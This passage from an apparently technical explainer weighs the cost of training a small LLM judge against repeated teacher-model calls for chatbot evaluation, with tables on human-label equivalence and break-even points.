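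| Judge's accuracy | One human label is worth at most |
|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 labels |
| 80% | 1.6 labels |
| 85% | 2.0 labels |
| 90% | 2.8 labels |
| 95% | 5.3 labels |

On MT-Bench, using GPT-4's verdicts reduced the number of human labels needed by less than half for all six chatbots. Larger savings are possible when the judge is much stronger than the chatbots, or when judging an answer is much easier than writing it. In one test on multiple-choice questions, using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped, but not enough to exceed the one-half limit for the strongest model.

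Measuring a win rate near 50% to within 3 points takes about 1,070 human labels, or about 535 if the judge halves the number needed. A small judge therefore cannot replace most of the human labels when the aim is to learn what people prefer, but it can replace the calls to the teacher.

### When the small judge pays for itself

Whether the small judge saves money depends on how many pairs it will judge. Suppose the teacher costs $0.005 per call and labels 50,000 training pairs with six calls each, which comes to $1,500. Training and checking cost another $500. After that, the small judge costs $0.0004 per pair, compared with $0.03 for six calls to the teacher. The break-even point is

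initial cost / (teacher's cost per pair − small judge's cost per pair) = $2,000 / $0.0296

or about 68,000 pairs. All these prices are assumptions, and changing them can move the result a long way:

| Change | Initial cost | Teacher's cost per pair in use | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $0.03 | 68,000 pairs |
| 10,000 training pairs are enough | $800 | $0.03 | 27,000 pairs |
| Human labels for checking add $1,200 | $3,200 | $0.03 | 108,000 pairs |
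| The teacher costs a tenth as much | $650 | $0.003 | 250,000 pairs |
| Two teacher calls per pair would do in use | $2,000 | $0.01 | 208,000 pairs |
| One teacher call per pair would do in use | $2,000 | $0.005 | 435,000 pairs |
| Four complete trainings a year | $8,000 a year | $0.03 | 270,000 pairs a year |

A cheaper teacher lowers the cost of the training labels, but it reduces the saving on each later pair by a larger proportion. If the teacher's price falls to a tenth after the evaluator has paid for the labels, the break-even point rises to 769,000 pairs. A more expensive teacher lowers the break-even point, but it would still be 52,000 pairs at the roughly 4 cents per judgment that Zhu and colleagues paid in 2023. As long as labelling and use take the same number of calls per pair, the break-even point can't fall below the number of training pairs.

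It is easy to overestimate how many teacher calls the small judge replaces. Six calls per pair make sense for training labels, but one call per pair, with the two answers in random order, is often enough to estimate a win rate over many questions. An evaluator who would otherwise make one teacher call per pair has to judge 435,000 pairs before the small judge saves money.

Retraining can repeat much of the initial cost because the small judge needs new labels for newer chatbots' answers. Sending doubtful pairs to the teacher costs less. If 10% of pairs go to the teacher, at six calls each, the break-even point rises only from 68,000 to 75,000.

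A team that compares two versions of its chatbot on 500 questions every week judges 26,000 pairs of answers a year. At that rate, it would need more than two and a half years to recover the $2,000 spent on the small judge, and it would probably have to retrain the judge before then. It should keep using the teacher unless privacy or a fixed standard matters more than cost. Comparing 22 chatbots with one another on 750 questions costs about $5,200 with six teacher calls per pair of answers, but $69 plus the initial $2,000 with the small judge, so the judge pays for itself in a single run.
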